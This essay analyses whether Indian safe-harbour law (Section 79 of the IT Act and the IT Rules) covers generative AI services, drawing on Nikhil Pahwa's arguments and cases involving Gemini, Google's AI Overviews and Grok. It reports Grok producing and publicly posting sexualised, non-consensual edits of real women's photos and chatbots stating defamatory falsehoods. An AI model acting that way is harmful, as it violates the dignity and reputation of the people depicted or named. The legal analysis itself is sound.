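# Nikhil Pahwa on safe harbour and platform liability for generative AI in India

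## What safe harbour protects, and why Pahwa defends it

Safe harbour is the legal rule that a company is not liable for other people's content that it carries, provided it meets certain conditions. In India, the rule is in Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), and it covers telecom operators, web hosts and social networks, among others. Chatbots and image generators have raised the question of whether it also covers a company whose own software produces the content. Nikhil Pahwa, an Indian technology journalist and campaigner, argues that platforms need this protection but that AI services publishing their own output should not have it.

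Pahwa founded MediaNama, a publication on Indian technology policy, in 2008 and still edits it. The CV on his website (Pahwa, 2025) dates his campaigning on the speech and liability provisions of the IT Act to 2011–2015. In 2015 he led SaveTheInternet.in, a campaign for net neutrality, the principle that telecom operators should treat all internet traffic alike. Asia Society's *Nikhil Pahwa (Class of 2019)* credits the campaign with over a million participants and with ending Free Basics, Facebook's scheme for free access to selected websites. He then co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, and chaired it until 2018. He is not a lawyer, and his case for safe harbour rests more on how platforms behave under threat than on the wording of the statute, although that wording decides who gets the protection.

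### From the definition to the exemption

Section 2(1)(w) of the Information Technology Act, 2000 defines an intermediary as anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or who provides any service with respect to that record. Its examples include search engines, web hosts, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. The definition applies "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company's status depends on how it handles each record. A firm that delivers other people's messages, for instance, is not an intermediary for a notice it writes itself. *The Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008*, which the Gazette of India published in February 2009, added this definition and the present Section 79 to the law, well over a decade before chatbots came into mass use.

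Under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, an intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available, even if another law provides otherwise. An Explanation at the end of the section defines "third party information" almost circularly, as information that an intermediary deals with in its capacity as an intermediary.

Under subsection (2), a company qualifies if it only provides access to a communication system over which other people's information is transmitted or stored, or if it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. In both cases it must also observe due diligence and follow the government's guidelines. *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan, 2025) likens the three prohibitions to the "mere conduit" rule in the European Union's E-Commerce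 Directive. The Directive has a separate exemption for hosts, who may be less passive so long as they remove unlawful content once they know of it. Section 79 has no express equivalent. On its face, it requires an Indian host both to act as a conduit and to remove unlawful content promptly, though Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan found no platform that had lost safe harbour for interfering with content.

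Subsection (3) removes the protection if the intermediary conspired in the unlawful act, or abetted, aided or induced it. The intermediary also loses protection if it receives "actual knowledge" of unlawful content, or a notification from the government, and fails to remove the material expeditiously.

Safe harbour therefore depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. Under rules issued in 2011, a complaint from another user was enough, and a platform that ignored one risked losing its immunity. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of knowledge, so that an intermediary loses safe harbour only if it disobeys a court order or a government notification. The Court reasoned that platforms receive huge numbers of complaints and would otherwise have to judge for themselves which speech was legal. (The same judgment struck down Section 66A, which had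 criminalised "grossly offensive" or "annoying" messages. Pahwa counts the case among those that "we fought and won".) The government wrote the narrower reading into its 2021 IT Rules for intermediaries, though a private notice is still enough for copyright infringement and for intimate images posted without consent.

The binding force of the 2015 reading is now in dispute. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court ruled against the social network X, which had challenged Sahyog, the government's portal for sending takedown orders. According to Tech Policy Press' *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech and State Power*, the court declined to follow *Shreya Singhal* because that judgment concerned the old 2011 rules. The digital-rights group SFLC.in, in its *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, objects that only the rules have changed since then.

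Most of the due diligence duties are in Rule 3(1) of the IT Rules. Clause (b) used to require only that a platform's terms of service forbid certain content. An amendment in October 2022 also required platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to stop users from posting it, and the clause now requires efforts by the platform "by itself" as well. It covers eleven kinds of content, the last of which is anything that violates any law in force. Read literally, the clause could require platforms to prevent unlawful posts rather than just warn users against them. A single unlawful upload would then remove the platform's immunity, even though the immunity is meant to cover such uploads. Kakkar and colleagues think this reading is wrong because a ministry's rule cannot cancel an exemption that Parliament enacted. They interpret the clause as requiring platforms to take some affirmative steps, but not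 to guarantee success.

A company that loses safe harbour is liable only if someone sues or prosecutes it and proves that the content was unlawful and that the company shares the blame for it. This can take many years. Kakkar and colleagues cite a criminal defamation case against Google that began in 2008 over posts on Google Groups. The courts took more than a decade to decide whether there should be a trial.

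### The same sentence, posted and generated

Suppose a user of a social network posts the false and defamatory claim that a named woman, the treasurer of her housing society, stole the repair fund. The platform received, stored and transmitted the post on the user's behalf, so it is an intermediary for that record. The user started the transmission by posting, and the platform did not change the post. If a ranking system decided whose feeds the post would reach, it is less certain whether the platform selected the receivers.

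If the platform has met its due diligence duties and the treasurer writes to complain, it may either delete the post or leave it up without losing safe harbour. Rule 3(1)(d) provides that voluntary removal of this kind does not breach the conditions of Section 79(2). If she obtains a court order and the platform ignores it, it loses that protection. The user who wrote the sentence has no safe harbour at any stage.

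Now suppose someone asks a chatbot why the treasurer resigned, and the reply contains the same sentence, word for word. The prompt is plainly the user's record. The reply is a different record, and it is doubtful on whose behalf the company produced it. Arguably it was for the person who asked, who wanted an answer and got one, but a newspaper also gives readers what they want, and nobody supposes that it writes on their behalf. The Explanation in Section 79 does not settle this, because it defines third-party information by the capacity in which the company acted, which is the point in dispute.

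Of the three prohibitions in Section 79(2)(b), the one on selecting the receiver is the easiest for the company to satisfy, because the person who typed the prompt chose to receive the reply. Whether the company initiated the transmission is arguable, since the prompt set it off but the company's system sent it. The company's claim looks weakest on selecting or modifying the information, because the model put the words together and no third party had supplied them in that form. But much depends on the facts. If the user had typed out the accusation and asked only for better grammar, the substance would be the user's. If the chatbot had copied the sentence from a web page it had just looked up, the company would resemble a search engine, which Section 2(1)(w) expressly includes among intermediaries. The alternative condition, merely providing access to a communication system, does not help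 the company much either, because it too concerns information that third parties make available.

When people on Twitter protested in July 2024 that Meta's chatbot told jokes about Hindu gods, Pahwa (2024) replied in *About offensive AI outputs* that an output depends on the user's prompt and context as well as on the model and its training. He wrote that "we don't know" whether the developer, the user or the person who published the screenshot is liable.

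Removal on notice also fits chatbots badly. Pahwa pointed out in the same piece that a chatbot generates each answer afresh rather than fetching a stored joke or fact. Even if a company obeys an order to delete one saved conversation, the next person who asks about the treasurer may get the accusation in slightly different words. Due diligence under Rule 3(1)(b) is only a condition of the exemption. It cannot create an exemption for a company that is not an intermediary, even though the rule's reference to efforts "by itself" might seem to cover a company's own output.

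The most recent AI-specific rule does not help with this example either. An amendment of February 2026 brought "synthetically generated information" into the IT Rules, but Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026) describes the term as covering audio, visual and audio-visual material, so a written sentence falls outside it.

In *Pushing the limits of free speech in the age of Grok*, senior advocate Madhavi Divan traces the difficulty to safe harbour's assumption that intermediaries are largely passive and host or transmit what users make. She asks whether a system that generates images should count as a publisher, someone who puts out content as its own and so answers for it, but leaves the question open. The 2024 dispute over an answer by Google's Gemini about Narendra Modi raised a further doubt about whether a reply that only one person sees has reached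 the public at all.

### Carriers of speech

Pahwa's general defence of immunity does not depend on the outcome under these clauses. He gave it in April 2026, in an interview with The Wire about changes to the IT Rules that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had just proposed. "These platforms are carriers of our speech," he said, so he argued that the law has to protect them. He thinks the law has turned them into censors instead.

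The argument is about incentives. A platform loses very little by deleting a lawful post, because it annoys only one user among millions (Pahwa calls users "fungible"), but it may be held liable for keeping a post that a court later finds unlawful. So it complies first to avoid liability, and the speaker loses the post without having had a say. Even if the accusation against the treasurer were true, the platform could not know that. If her complaint alone were enough to expose it to a lawsuit, its safest choice would be to delete the post, and the members of the housing society would not learn where their money went.

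Pahwa said intimate images posted without consent should come down fast, because anyone can see that they are wrong. He would leave contestable speech to judges, though he conceded that they cannot handle the volume and that he has no solution. Defamation is nearly always contestable, so under his scheme the falsely accused treasurer has to wait for a court while the post stays up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability* acknowledges the same problem with Section 230, the American immunity law, which protects lawful speech that platforms might otherwise remove for fear of liability but also lets them tolerate harmful speech.

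Pahwa's evidence that platforms remove too much content comes largely from private conversations with people at the companies, who he says have "all given up" resisting. Kakkar and colleagues support him on one point, that short deadlines for deciding complaints lead platforms to over-remove. But nearly everything he described in the interview concerns orders from the state, which can pressure platforms in other ways than by threatening their safe harbour. A stronger Section 79 would therefore remove only one reason for over-removal. Defying a blocking order under Section 69A of the IT Act, a separate and confidential power, is punishable by a fine and up to seven years in prison. Large social networks must also keep a compliance officer in India, who can be personally liable, and Pahwa spoke of ministry officials haranguing executives in meetings.

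### Platforms that rank and promote

Critics of safe harbour answer that "carrier" no longer describes what these companies do. The government argued this in 2023, when it consulted on a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act. According to Sachin Dhawan's *Safe harbour protection*, it reasoned that platforms are no longer "dumb pipes" because they actively curate what users see, and so they probably no longer need immunity. Raghav Ahooja's *Rethinking India's intermediary liability regime* makes a similar legal argument, that curating a news feed may turn some social networks into publishers by design.

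The statute gives this objection some support. A recommender system, the software that decides which posts each user sees, arguably selects both the information and its receiver. Kakkar and colleagues call the point unclear and note that no court has found a recommender system to breach Section 79. The proviso in Rule 3(1)(d) protects a platform that takes content down, but it does not mention recommending content.

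Pahwa published *The balance of power between users, platforms and the government* (Pahwa, 2024) on 1 September 2024, after French police had arrested the founder of Telegram. The column described safe harbour as the principle that treats platforms as "mere messengers". Pahwa also wrote that platforms may act politically, and that users need protection from their "unilateral actions" as well as from governments. He cited platforms' power to "moderate and prioritise content" as a difficulty for regulators, especially in the United States, where the Supreme Court had suggested that such choices may be protected speech. He proposed clear rules on transparency and accountability for both platforms and governments, while keeping safe harbour in place.

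This answers part of the objection. A platform that fears lawsuits will over-remove posts whether or not it ranks them, and one that ranks may remove more because it has better tools for finding risky material. Ending immunity because of ranking would punish speakers for something the platform did. But he does not address the harm that ranking itself causes. If a recommender system showed two million strangers the false accusation that a user wrote, when it would otherwise have reached twenty neighbours, most of the audience came from the platform's ranking. Neither the column nor the interview offers a test for when promotion becomes the platform's own act.

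The incentive argument also supports immunity for AI companies, which is more than Pahwa needs. An AI company liable for every sentence its chatbot wrote would have the same reason to be cautious, and could refuse questions about named people, including questions with true and useful answers. Over-removal therefore can't be the reason to give platforms immunity but deny it to AI services. That distinction has to rest on the other half of his phrase, that a carrier carries *our* speech, which requires someone other than the company to have spoken.

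## Gemini's answer about Modi in 2024: who answers for a private chat

In February 2024 an X user posted screenshots of Gemini, Google's chatbot, answering whether Narendra Modi is a fascist. It replied that India's prime minister had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". The reasons it gave were that his party, the BJP, was Hindu nationalist, cracked down on dissent and used violence against religious minorities. Its answers to similar questions about foreign politicians had been more guarded. According to Scroll's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply* (2024), Gemini called the question about Volodymyr Zelenskyy "complex and highly contested" and answered the one about Donald Trump by suggesting the user try Google Search.

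A journalist at the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" and asked the government to take note. On 23 February Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, wrote on X that Gemini's answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code that he did not name. Google said the next day that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. The Tribune's *AI tool 'not reliable': Google; no exemption under law, says Centre* quotes the minister's reply, "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law."

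Chandrasekhar had taken the same position in November 2023, after Bard, as Gemini was then called, reportedly declined to summarise an article because its publisher allegedly spread false information. According to The Tribune, he said that biased AI models breach Rule 3(1)(b) and that users could file police complaints against the platforms.

The rule does not fit the complaint well. It mainly concerns what users post, and Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, pointed out in Scroll's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* that the IT Rules do not mention bias. Even without safe harbour, Google would have been liable only if the reply about Modi broke some other law, which looks hard to prove. The Wire called the reply a statement of fact, since people had made the accusation.

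### The advisory of March 2024

On 1 March MeitY sent platforms an advisory on AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), platforms were to seek the ministry's "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to users in India. They also had to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process, and to label synthetic media and text. The ministry gave them 15 days to report what they had done.

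After start-ups and investors protested, Chandrasekhar said that only large platforms needed permission, and he described the process as an "insurance policy" for companies that consumers could otherwise sue. The lawyer Apar Gupta asked which statute gave the ministry this power. Another lawyer, Mishi Choudhary, asked how the government could insure anyone against a private lawsuit. The ministry soon withdrew the advisory, and *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the withdrawal as evidence of agility. The replacement advisory, dated 15 March, dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label the output of unreliable models as possibly wrong.

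The first advisory directed platforms not to let their AI models permit *users* to host or share unlawful content, which follows the wording of Rule 3(1)(b). It also directed them to ensure that their own "computer resource" did not permit bias, which does cover what a company's model writes. But both instructions were addressed to "intermediaries or platforms", and the advisory left unclear whether an AI company is an intermediary when its own model has composed the answer.

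### Pahwa's argument

In early March 2024, Pahwa told Scroll that a conversation with a chatbot is private, and that the person who took a screenshot and circulated it has to be treated differently from the chatbot, which "did not make the information public". His approach differed from the minister's, and he did not discuss whether the answer was biased. He restated the argument in January 2026 in The Quint's *Grok’s AI Images of Women*, writing that Bard could not be held responsible for its response "because it was a private chat" and that, if anything, the user was responsible for broadcasting that view on X.

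The argument can be set out like this:

1. Gemini gave the answer in a private chat with one user.
2. Giving an answer to one user in private does not make it public.
3. The user made it public by posting it on X.
4. So the user, and not Google, is responsible for the broadcast.

This conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than what Pahwa wrote in 2026. To show that Google is not responsible for the *response*, he needs a further premise, that a company answers for its chatbot's words only if the company itself makes them public. He does not defend that premise in either place. He was also more cautious in 2024, and the 2026 article summarises his statements from that year more firmly than he made them. Treating the chatbot "differently" from the person with the screenshot leaves room for both to be responsible for something. He told Scroll that it was still undetermined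 who owns an output, since the user, the developer and the algorithm all contribute to it. In July 2024, writing about Meta's chatbot, he still thought that nobody knew who was liable.

He also gave Scroll a practical reason, warning that holding a chatbot's creator liable for output "given to a specific user" would harm the development of publicly usable AI in India. He makes the same incentive argument for platforms. It would apply equally to an answer that the whole country could see, so it gives no independent support for treating private answers differently.

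Holding the user responsible is also odd in this case because the screenshots circulated as a complaint about Gemini. If nobody had posted them, neither the minister nor Modi would have known what answers the chatbot was giving. A rule that made whoever publishes the screenshot liable, but not the provider, would discourage users from exposing a chatbot's errors. Pahwa does not go that far, since being responsible for a broadcast is not the same as being liable for it, but his argument leaves nobody but the user to hold responsible.

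### Two separate questions

Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at the firm Trilegal, also thought that Google had not broken the rule, but for a different reason. He told Scroll that Rule 3(1)(b) deals with third-party information. A chatbot learns from millions of opinions about the prime minister and then composes a response, so it is not passing on any one person's words. On this view, it makes no difference whether the chat was private, because the answer would not be third-party information even if Google had published it.

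Narendran's argument has a drawback for Google that is harder to see in Pahwa's. If the reply falls outside Rule 3(1)(b) because it is Google's own composition, it falls outside safe harbour for the same reason. Narendran seems to accept this, because he wants new protection for AI companies, subject to safeguards such as filters. Trilegal's *Regulation of AI in India* mentions his idea of a separate safe harbour for generative AI, based on a duty of care for developers, which he would hardly propose if Section 79 already protected them.

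Whether a provider is an intermediary and whether it has published anything are separate questions, and Pahwa's argument can blur them. If a bank falsely tells a landlord by letter that a prospective tenant has defaulted on three loans, the bank is not an intermediary for that letter, because it wrote it. It has not broadcast anything either, since only the landlord has read the letter. The tenant may still have a claim against the bank. The postal service carried someone else's words, and that would still be true if the bank had sent copies to every landlord in Delhi.

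A chatbot's private answer looks more like the bank's letter than the postal service's delivery of it. The privacy of the chat limits how many people read the accusation, but it does not make the company a carrier. Even if the company is not a carrier, it may have done nothing unlawful. On whether a company counts as a carrier, Supreme Court Observer cites two Delhi High Court cases, *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016) and *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018), for a distinction between passive intermediaries and proactive ones, which may lose their immunity. Neither case involved a chatbot or was decided on the size of an audience.

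### How many readers make a publication

Pahwa uses "publish" in its everyday sense of making something public, but defamation law uses the word more broadly. In civil cases, Indian courts follow the English common law, under which a statement is published once it reaches even one person other than the person it concerns. If a neighbour asks a chatbot why the treasurer of the housing society resigned, and reads that she stole the repair fund, the accusation has been published even if the neighbour never repeats it. It would not have been published if the treasurer had asked the question herself and nobody else had seen the reply.

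So the second premise is true of broadcasting but does not settle defamation. The third premise is also true, but it does not necessarily relieve the provider of liability. A person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable for the repetition, and the common law can also hold the original speaker responsible for it if the repetition was a natural and probable result of the original statement. People often post screenshots of chatbot answers, so a court could find both the user and the company liable.

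Criminal defamation in India also requires that the accused intended to harm someone's reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that the words would harm it. This is hard to apply to a company that did not know what its model had written. The size of the audience affects damages too. The treasurer would recover much less for one neighbour's chat than for a post that the whole city had read, and Pahwa is right to hold the person who posted it responsible for the difference. But the privacy of chats can matter less than he supposes, because much the same false answer given in ten thousand separate chats reaches ten thousand people even if no user posts it.

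A chatbot's answer can harm the user even if nobody else sees it. If someone follows wrong advice about a medicine or a court deadline, a claim for negligence or under consumer law does not depend on publication. Chandrasekhar assumed as much when he said that consumers could sue untested platforms. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that a company should not be able to choose which of its chatbot's statements to honour, because that would give firms a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software that absolves them of mistakes. Pahwa told Scroll that people cannot rely on chatbots for accuracy or facts, which is sensible advice to users but does not show that the provider owes them nothing.

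### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), decided a closely related case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Someone had searched for the name of a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

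German law distinguishes between a party that causes an infringement directly and one that only contributes to it. Search engines had belonged to the second group, so they had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The court put Google in the first group for its overviews because they presented findings in their own words and structure and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for the results. The court refused it both the European Union's exemption for hosts and the lighter duties of search engines.

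Google argued that users know they should check AI answers and can do so by following the links. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is normally still responsible for it even if others can disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the claims. The court was concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue.

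Pahwa's argument leaves the same gap. If the neighbour reads the accusation against the treasurer and quietly stops trusting her, no user has broadcast anything and, on his 2026 wording, the provider is not responsible either. The Munich evidence was also private in his sense, and included emails in which one man sent another the overviews he had seen. But the court's reasons for attributing the text to Google do not depend on how many people had read it.

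An overview is not quite like a private chat, however. Anyone who types the same few words into a search engine may get much the same text, whereas a long conversation can depend heavily on what the user has fed into it. The question about Modi was short, which makes it more like a search. But the reply differed from the overview in the Munich case because it reported criticism that people had really made, while the court relied most on claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also thought that Google could check an overview against the pages it was based on. A chatbot that answers from its training alone gives no list of pages to check.

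The ruling is also more limited than some commentary suggests. The court granted an interim injunction, which requires no fault under German law, and awarded no damages. The publisher had already complained by email and through Google's online form, so the court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint. Cofone (2026), in *AI Overviews and the Limits of the Search Safe Harbor*, notes that the decision is provisional and that Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. None of these rulings binds an Indian court, which would have to start from the words of Section 79.

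The court's emphasis on control is still awkward for Pahwa, because he made a similar observation in The Quint when he wrote that Bard blocked such outputs "by design" after the Modi incident. The user could delete a post, but only Google could change the answer the next person would get. Google's caution also had a drawback, since it limited what people could learn from Gemini even though no court had found the original answer unlawful. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* reports that, a few weeks after the dispute, the company restricted the election questions Gemini would answer and applied the policy in India just before a general election.

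## Grok's images on X in 2026: when the AI service is the publisher

Gemini's answer about Modi stayed private until a user posted it. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also works inside X, where it replies publicly from its own account when users tag it in a post. In late 2025, X began letting people use Grok to edit photos that others had posted, and within days many were asking it to undress women. DiResta and Szóka (2026) describe users getting Grok to replace a real person's clothes with a transparent bikini, or with nothing but oil. Users could also have Grok post the result in the replies of the person they wanted to harass.

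Pahwa had already heard from the singer Shreya Ghoshal, who spent more than a year trying to get X to remove manipulated images of her. He wrote in The Quint in January 2026 that the editing tool had extended the problem from celebrities to everyone, because anybody could now make such pictures of anybody.

### The ministry's notice and X's reply

MeitY sent X a notice on 2 January. According to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026), the ministry complained that users were using Grok to make and share obscene images of women, and blamed X's safeguards. It addressed X as a "significant social media intermediary", the class of large social networks with extra duties, and reminded the company that it must remove sexual images within 24 hours of a complaint. The ministry told X to review how Grok handled prompts and images, take down unlawful content,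 suspend offenders and report back within 72 hours. If X did not comply, it could lose safe harbour and its officers could face prosecution.

X got two more days and replied on 7 January. *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* (Sinha, 2026) reports that the reply described X's takedown policies at length but gave too little detail about what X had removed and how it would prevent a repeat. Officials called the reply inadequate the same day, according to ThePrint's *Reply not adequate*. Government sources later told Storyboard18 that X had "accepted its mistake", blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India’s Response to the Grok Debacle* (Deshpande and Anam, 2026) points out that nobody had independently verified the number of victims or whether the fixes worked.

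Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, while India's ministry corresponded with X. Supreme Court Observer concluded that X had kept its immunity, but this means less than it seems to because their exchange did not test safe harbour in court. Pahwa complained that the ministry was "pleading with X to follow the law instead of enforcing it", and attributed this to Musk's power.

### X as host, Grok as publisher

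Pahwa argued that X was at fault in two ways. As a platform, it had to make "reasonable efforts" under Rule 3(1)(b) to stop users from posting content that is obscene, invades bodily privacy or harasses people because of their gender. He thought the images were at least harassment and potentially obscene, though he acknowledged that one could question whether an AI-generated picture invades anyone's privacy. X had supplied the tool that made them, which he called the opposite of a reasonable effort.

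He also argued that Grok had published the images itself. He contrasted this with Gemini's private answer, for which he had blamed the user who broadcast it. Safe harbour could not apply, he wrote, because "the company that runs X is not an intermediary here."

The two arguments conflict if they concern the same picture and the same company. Rule 3(1)(b) applies to intermediaries and mainly covers what their users post. If X is not an intermediary for a picture, it cannot have breached an intermediary's duty over it, and if Grok published the picture, the user did not. A lawyer could plead them as alternatives, but Pahwa asserts both.

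X can be both a publisher and an intermediary if its role as an AI provider is kept apart from its role as a host. Suppose the treasurer of a housing society posts a photo from its annual dinner. A neighbour replies, tagging Grok and asking it to put her in a bikini. Grok posts the altered picture underneath, and other members save it and post copies. X hosts the treasurer's photo, the neighbour's request and the copies for the people who posted them, so for those posts it is an intermediary with a duty to make reasonable efforts. The argument that X is a publisher applies only to Grok's reply. Pahwa's word "here" suggests that he had some such division in mind, but he doesn't spell it out, and he also applies the reasonable-efforts rule to Grok's output.

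X could fix a failure of due diligence with better filters and faster removal, but no amount of moderation would give it safe harbour for a picture that counts as its own content.

It also matters which company is the publisher. ThePrint's *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, by the director of the Esya Centre, a think-tank, describes xAI as X's parent company. If the law treats the two companies as separate legal persons, X could be the intermediary for Grok's post while xAI is its publisher, and both of Pahwa's arguments could apply to the same image. The article raises the question of whether the rules would differ for Perplexity, another company's AI service that also operates on X. It would be strange to call X the author of Perplexity's replies. Pahwa treats Grok's owner and X's operator as one company, and the ministry also described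 Grok as X's product.

The ministry's warning that X might lose safe harbour does not fit well with Pahwa's argument that X, as the publisher of Grok's pictures, never had safe harbour for them. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh, in *Artificial Intelligence under India’s IT Rules*, explain why neither side was likely to raise this. The government regulates AI services by applying intermediaries' duties to them, so denying that they are intermediaries would undermine its own rules, and the companies want to keep their immunity. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh expect the challenge to come from private litigants, who gain if safe harbour fails. In July 2026 the government told Parliament only that the answer depends on a service's nature and functions, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

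### Musk's answer and X's terms

Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Pahwa called this "a smart sleight of hand". He wrote that a swimsuit picture may not be illegal in most countries unless it is pornographic, so the threat would not apply to much of the abuse. A victim could complain, but X might be slow to act, and the picture would have hurt her by then. He also objected that Musk treated making a picture as the same as uploading one, which left only the user responsible.

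Musk was right that the user can be liable. Section 67 of the IT Act, which the ministry cited, punishes anyone who publishes or transmits obscene material electronically or causes it to be published, and the neighbour who tells Grok to post such a picture has arguably caused its publication. But the neighbour's liability does not rule out the company's. Pahwa accuses Musk of focusing on publishing to avoid the unsettled question of who is liable for an AI system's output. Pahwa's own answer also relies on publishing, and differs from Musk's mainly on who the publisher is.

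X's terms of service make content the "sole responsibility of the person who posted, generated, inputted, or created such Content". Pahwa replied that a company's terms cannot override the law. He is right, and this matters most for people who appear in someone else's photo but have never used X, because they never agreed to those terms. At most, the terms could settle how X and the neighbour divide the cost.

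### On whose behalf Grok edits a photo

The best argument for calling Grok an intermediary relies on the words "any service with respect to that record" in Section 2(1)(w). Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think a reply Grok posts when tagged could qualify, because the original post already exists, the reply leaves it unchanged and a user asked for it. They note that the Delhi High Court has allowed intermediaries to do much more than carry messages. For example, it accepted that Amazon could store and pack other sellers' goods. They also suggest that users who direct the system may legally count as the originators of its output, which would make that output third-party information.

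Rajkotwala and Ghopesh are writing about replies to posts, but an edited photo seems to fit their theory even better, since Grok starts from a picture that X already hosts. They see the company as closer to a publisher when nobody can trace the output to the original post or to the user's instructions. The neighbour's instructions were clear, which leads to the uncomfortable result that the company's claim to be an intermediary gets stronger the more explicitly a harasser describes what he wants. It is also hard to say on whose behalf the company acts, because X stores the photo for the treasurer but Grok alters it for the neighbour.

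Agrawal (2025), in *Unpacking MeitY’s Proposed IT Rules Amendments*, sets out a different defence, though he sees reasonable arguments on both sides. Under this defence, developers lack a publisher's editorial control because, although they choose the training data and methods, the model keeps learning from users in ways they do not control. This overstates how much most models change in use, because companies usually keep a model's learned parameters fixed between versions. Companies also steer the output directly. In July 2025, xAI traced Grok's bad behaviour on X to particular lines in its instructions, including one telling it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

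On the other side, Agrawal notes that the output is a different record from the prompt. He cites *Google v. DRS Logistics*, in which, on his account, the Delhi High Court denied Google intermediary status for its advertising programme even though software selected and placed the advertisements automatically. Google's claim was stronger than an AI service's in one respect, because the advertisements came from advertisers. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh also doubt that ordinary chatbots are intermediaries, because a prompt mainly triggers an answer. If a prompt were enough, any system that processed user input could claim to be an intermediary.

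Even if Grok meets the definition, Section 79(2)(b) denies the exemption to a company that selects or modifies the information. The neighbour chose the bikini, but the model invented the treasurer's body under her clothes, which the photo did not show. The company could reply that the relevant information is the finished picture, which belongs to the neighbour, and that it transmitted this picture unchanged. But the model still made the picture, even though it did so at the neighbour's request.

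The case against safe harbour therefore looks stronger for these images, because the statutory objection is that the company made or changed the content. Pahwa gives a slightly different reason, writing that safe harbour was "never meant to apply to publishing". But X also publishes its users' posts, in the everyday sense of the word, and Section 79 exists to protect it when it does.

### Pictures that Grok does not post

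The two reasons would lead to different conclusions if X had Grok send the altered picture privately to the neighbour, who then posted it with a single tap. On the reasoning Pahwa applied to Gemini, the neighbour would have broadcast the picture and Grok would only have answered a private request, even though the housing society would see the same picture. The statutory objection to Grok's part in making it would still apply, because the model would have altered the photo just as much.

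Pahwa's complaint about data protection applies more closely to this case. He wrote that India's Digital Personal Data Protection law does not protect the privacy of personal data that people have put online themselves. On his reading, a woman who posts her photo on X or Instagram therefore cannot use that law to object when someone feeds the photo to an AI tool. X's terms also include a licence to "adapt, modify, publish" what users post and "to let others do the same", a phrase he did not find in Instagram's or Facebook's terms. He concluded that people have no protection against manipulation of the photos they post on X.

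That is too sweeping even by his own account, since he had just argued that the IT Rules require platforms to act against such images. He also mentions the actor Anil Kapoor, who went to court to protect his "personality rights", a person's control over the use of their name and likeness. The exemption he describes covers the photo the treasurer posted, but she did not make public the body Grok invented, so a court might not extend the exemption to the altered picture.

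Still, a rule about consent can apply when someone edits the photo, before anyone publishes it. Deshpande and Anam of the Internet Freedom Foundation criticise the ministry for treating the images mainly as obscene or vulgar. They think it is wrong to make such an image without the woman's consent, whether or not a court would call it obscene. Pahwa ends his article with a similar point, that "consent should never be optional", but he does not use it to revise what he said about private chats.

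### What X could have blocked

Pahwa concedes in the article that AI companies cannot prevent a model from generating outputs once they have trained it on certain data. Shortly afterwards he writes that X could have blocked the obscene images "by design", as Bard did after the Modi incident. Taken literally, the two statements conflict on whether X is to blame.

Both can be true if the first is about the model and the second about the product. A model trained on enough pictures of people can produce a nude image, and its developer cannot guarantee that it never will. But X decided to let strangers edit other people's photos and have Grok post the results automatically. Without retraining the model, X could have refused requests to undress real people, filtered the finished pictures or left the feature out. The Esya Centre's director argues that providers may deserve safe harbour when sophisticated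 users get around their safeguards. The requests DiResta and Szóka describe were in plain language and needed no such skill.

The concession still creates a problem for the publisher argument. If a company is liable for everything unlawful that its AI service publishes, it will sometimes be liable for outputs that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. Pahwa does not say whether he accepts this. He objects to platforms that let an AI service publish "without adequate checks and balances", which suggests that a company with adequate checks should be treated more leniently. Agrawal explicitly proposes making liability depend on whether the developer took every available and practical step to prevent harm. X would probably fail this test over the bikini pictures because they were so predictable. But a newspaper cannot normally defend a libel claim by showing that it has a careful editor,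 so under this test Grok would face a more lenient standard than an ordinary publisher.

### Grok's political replies in March 2025

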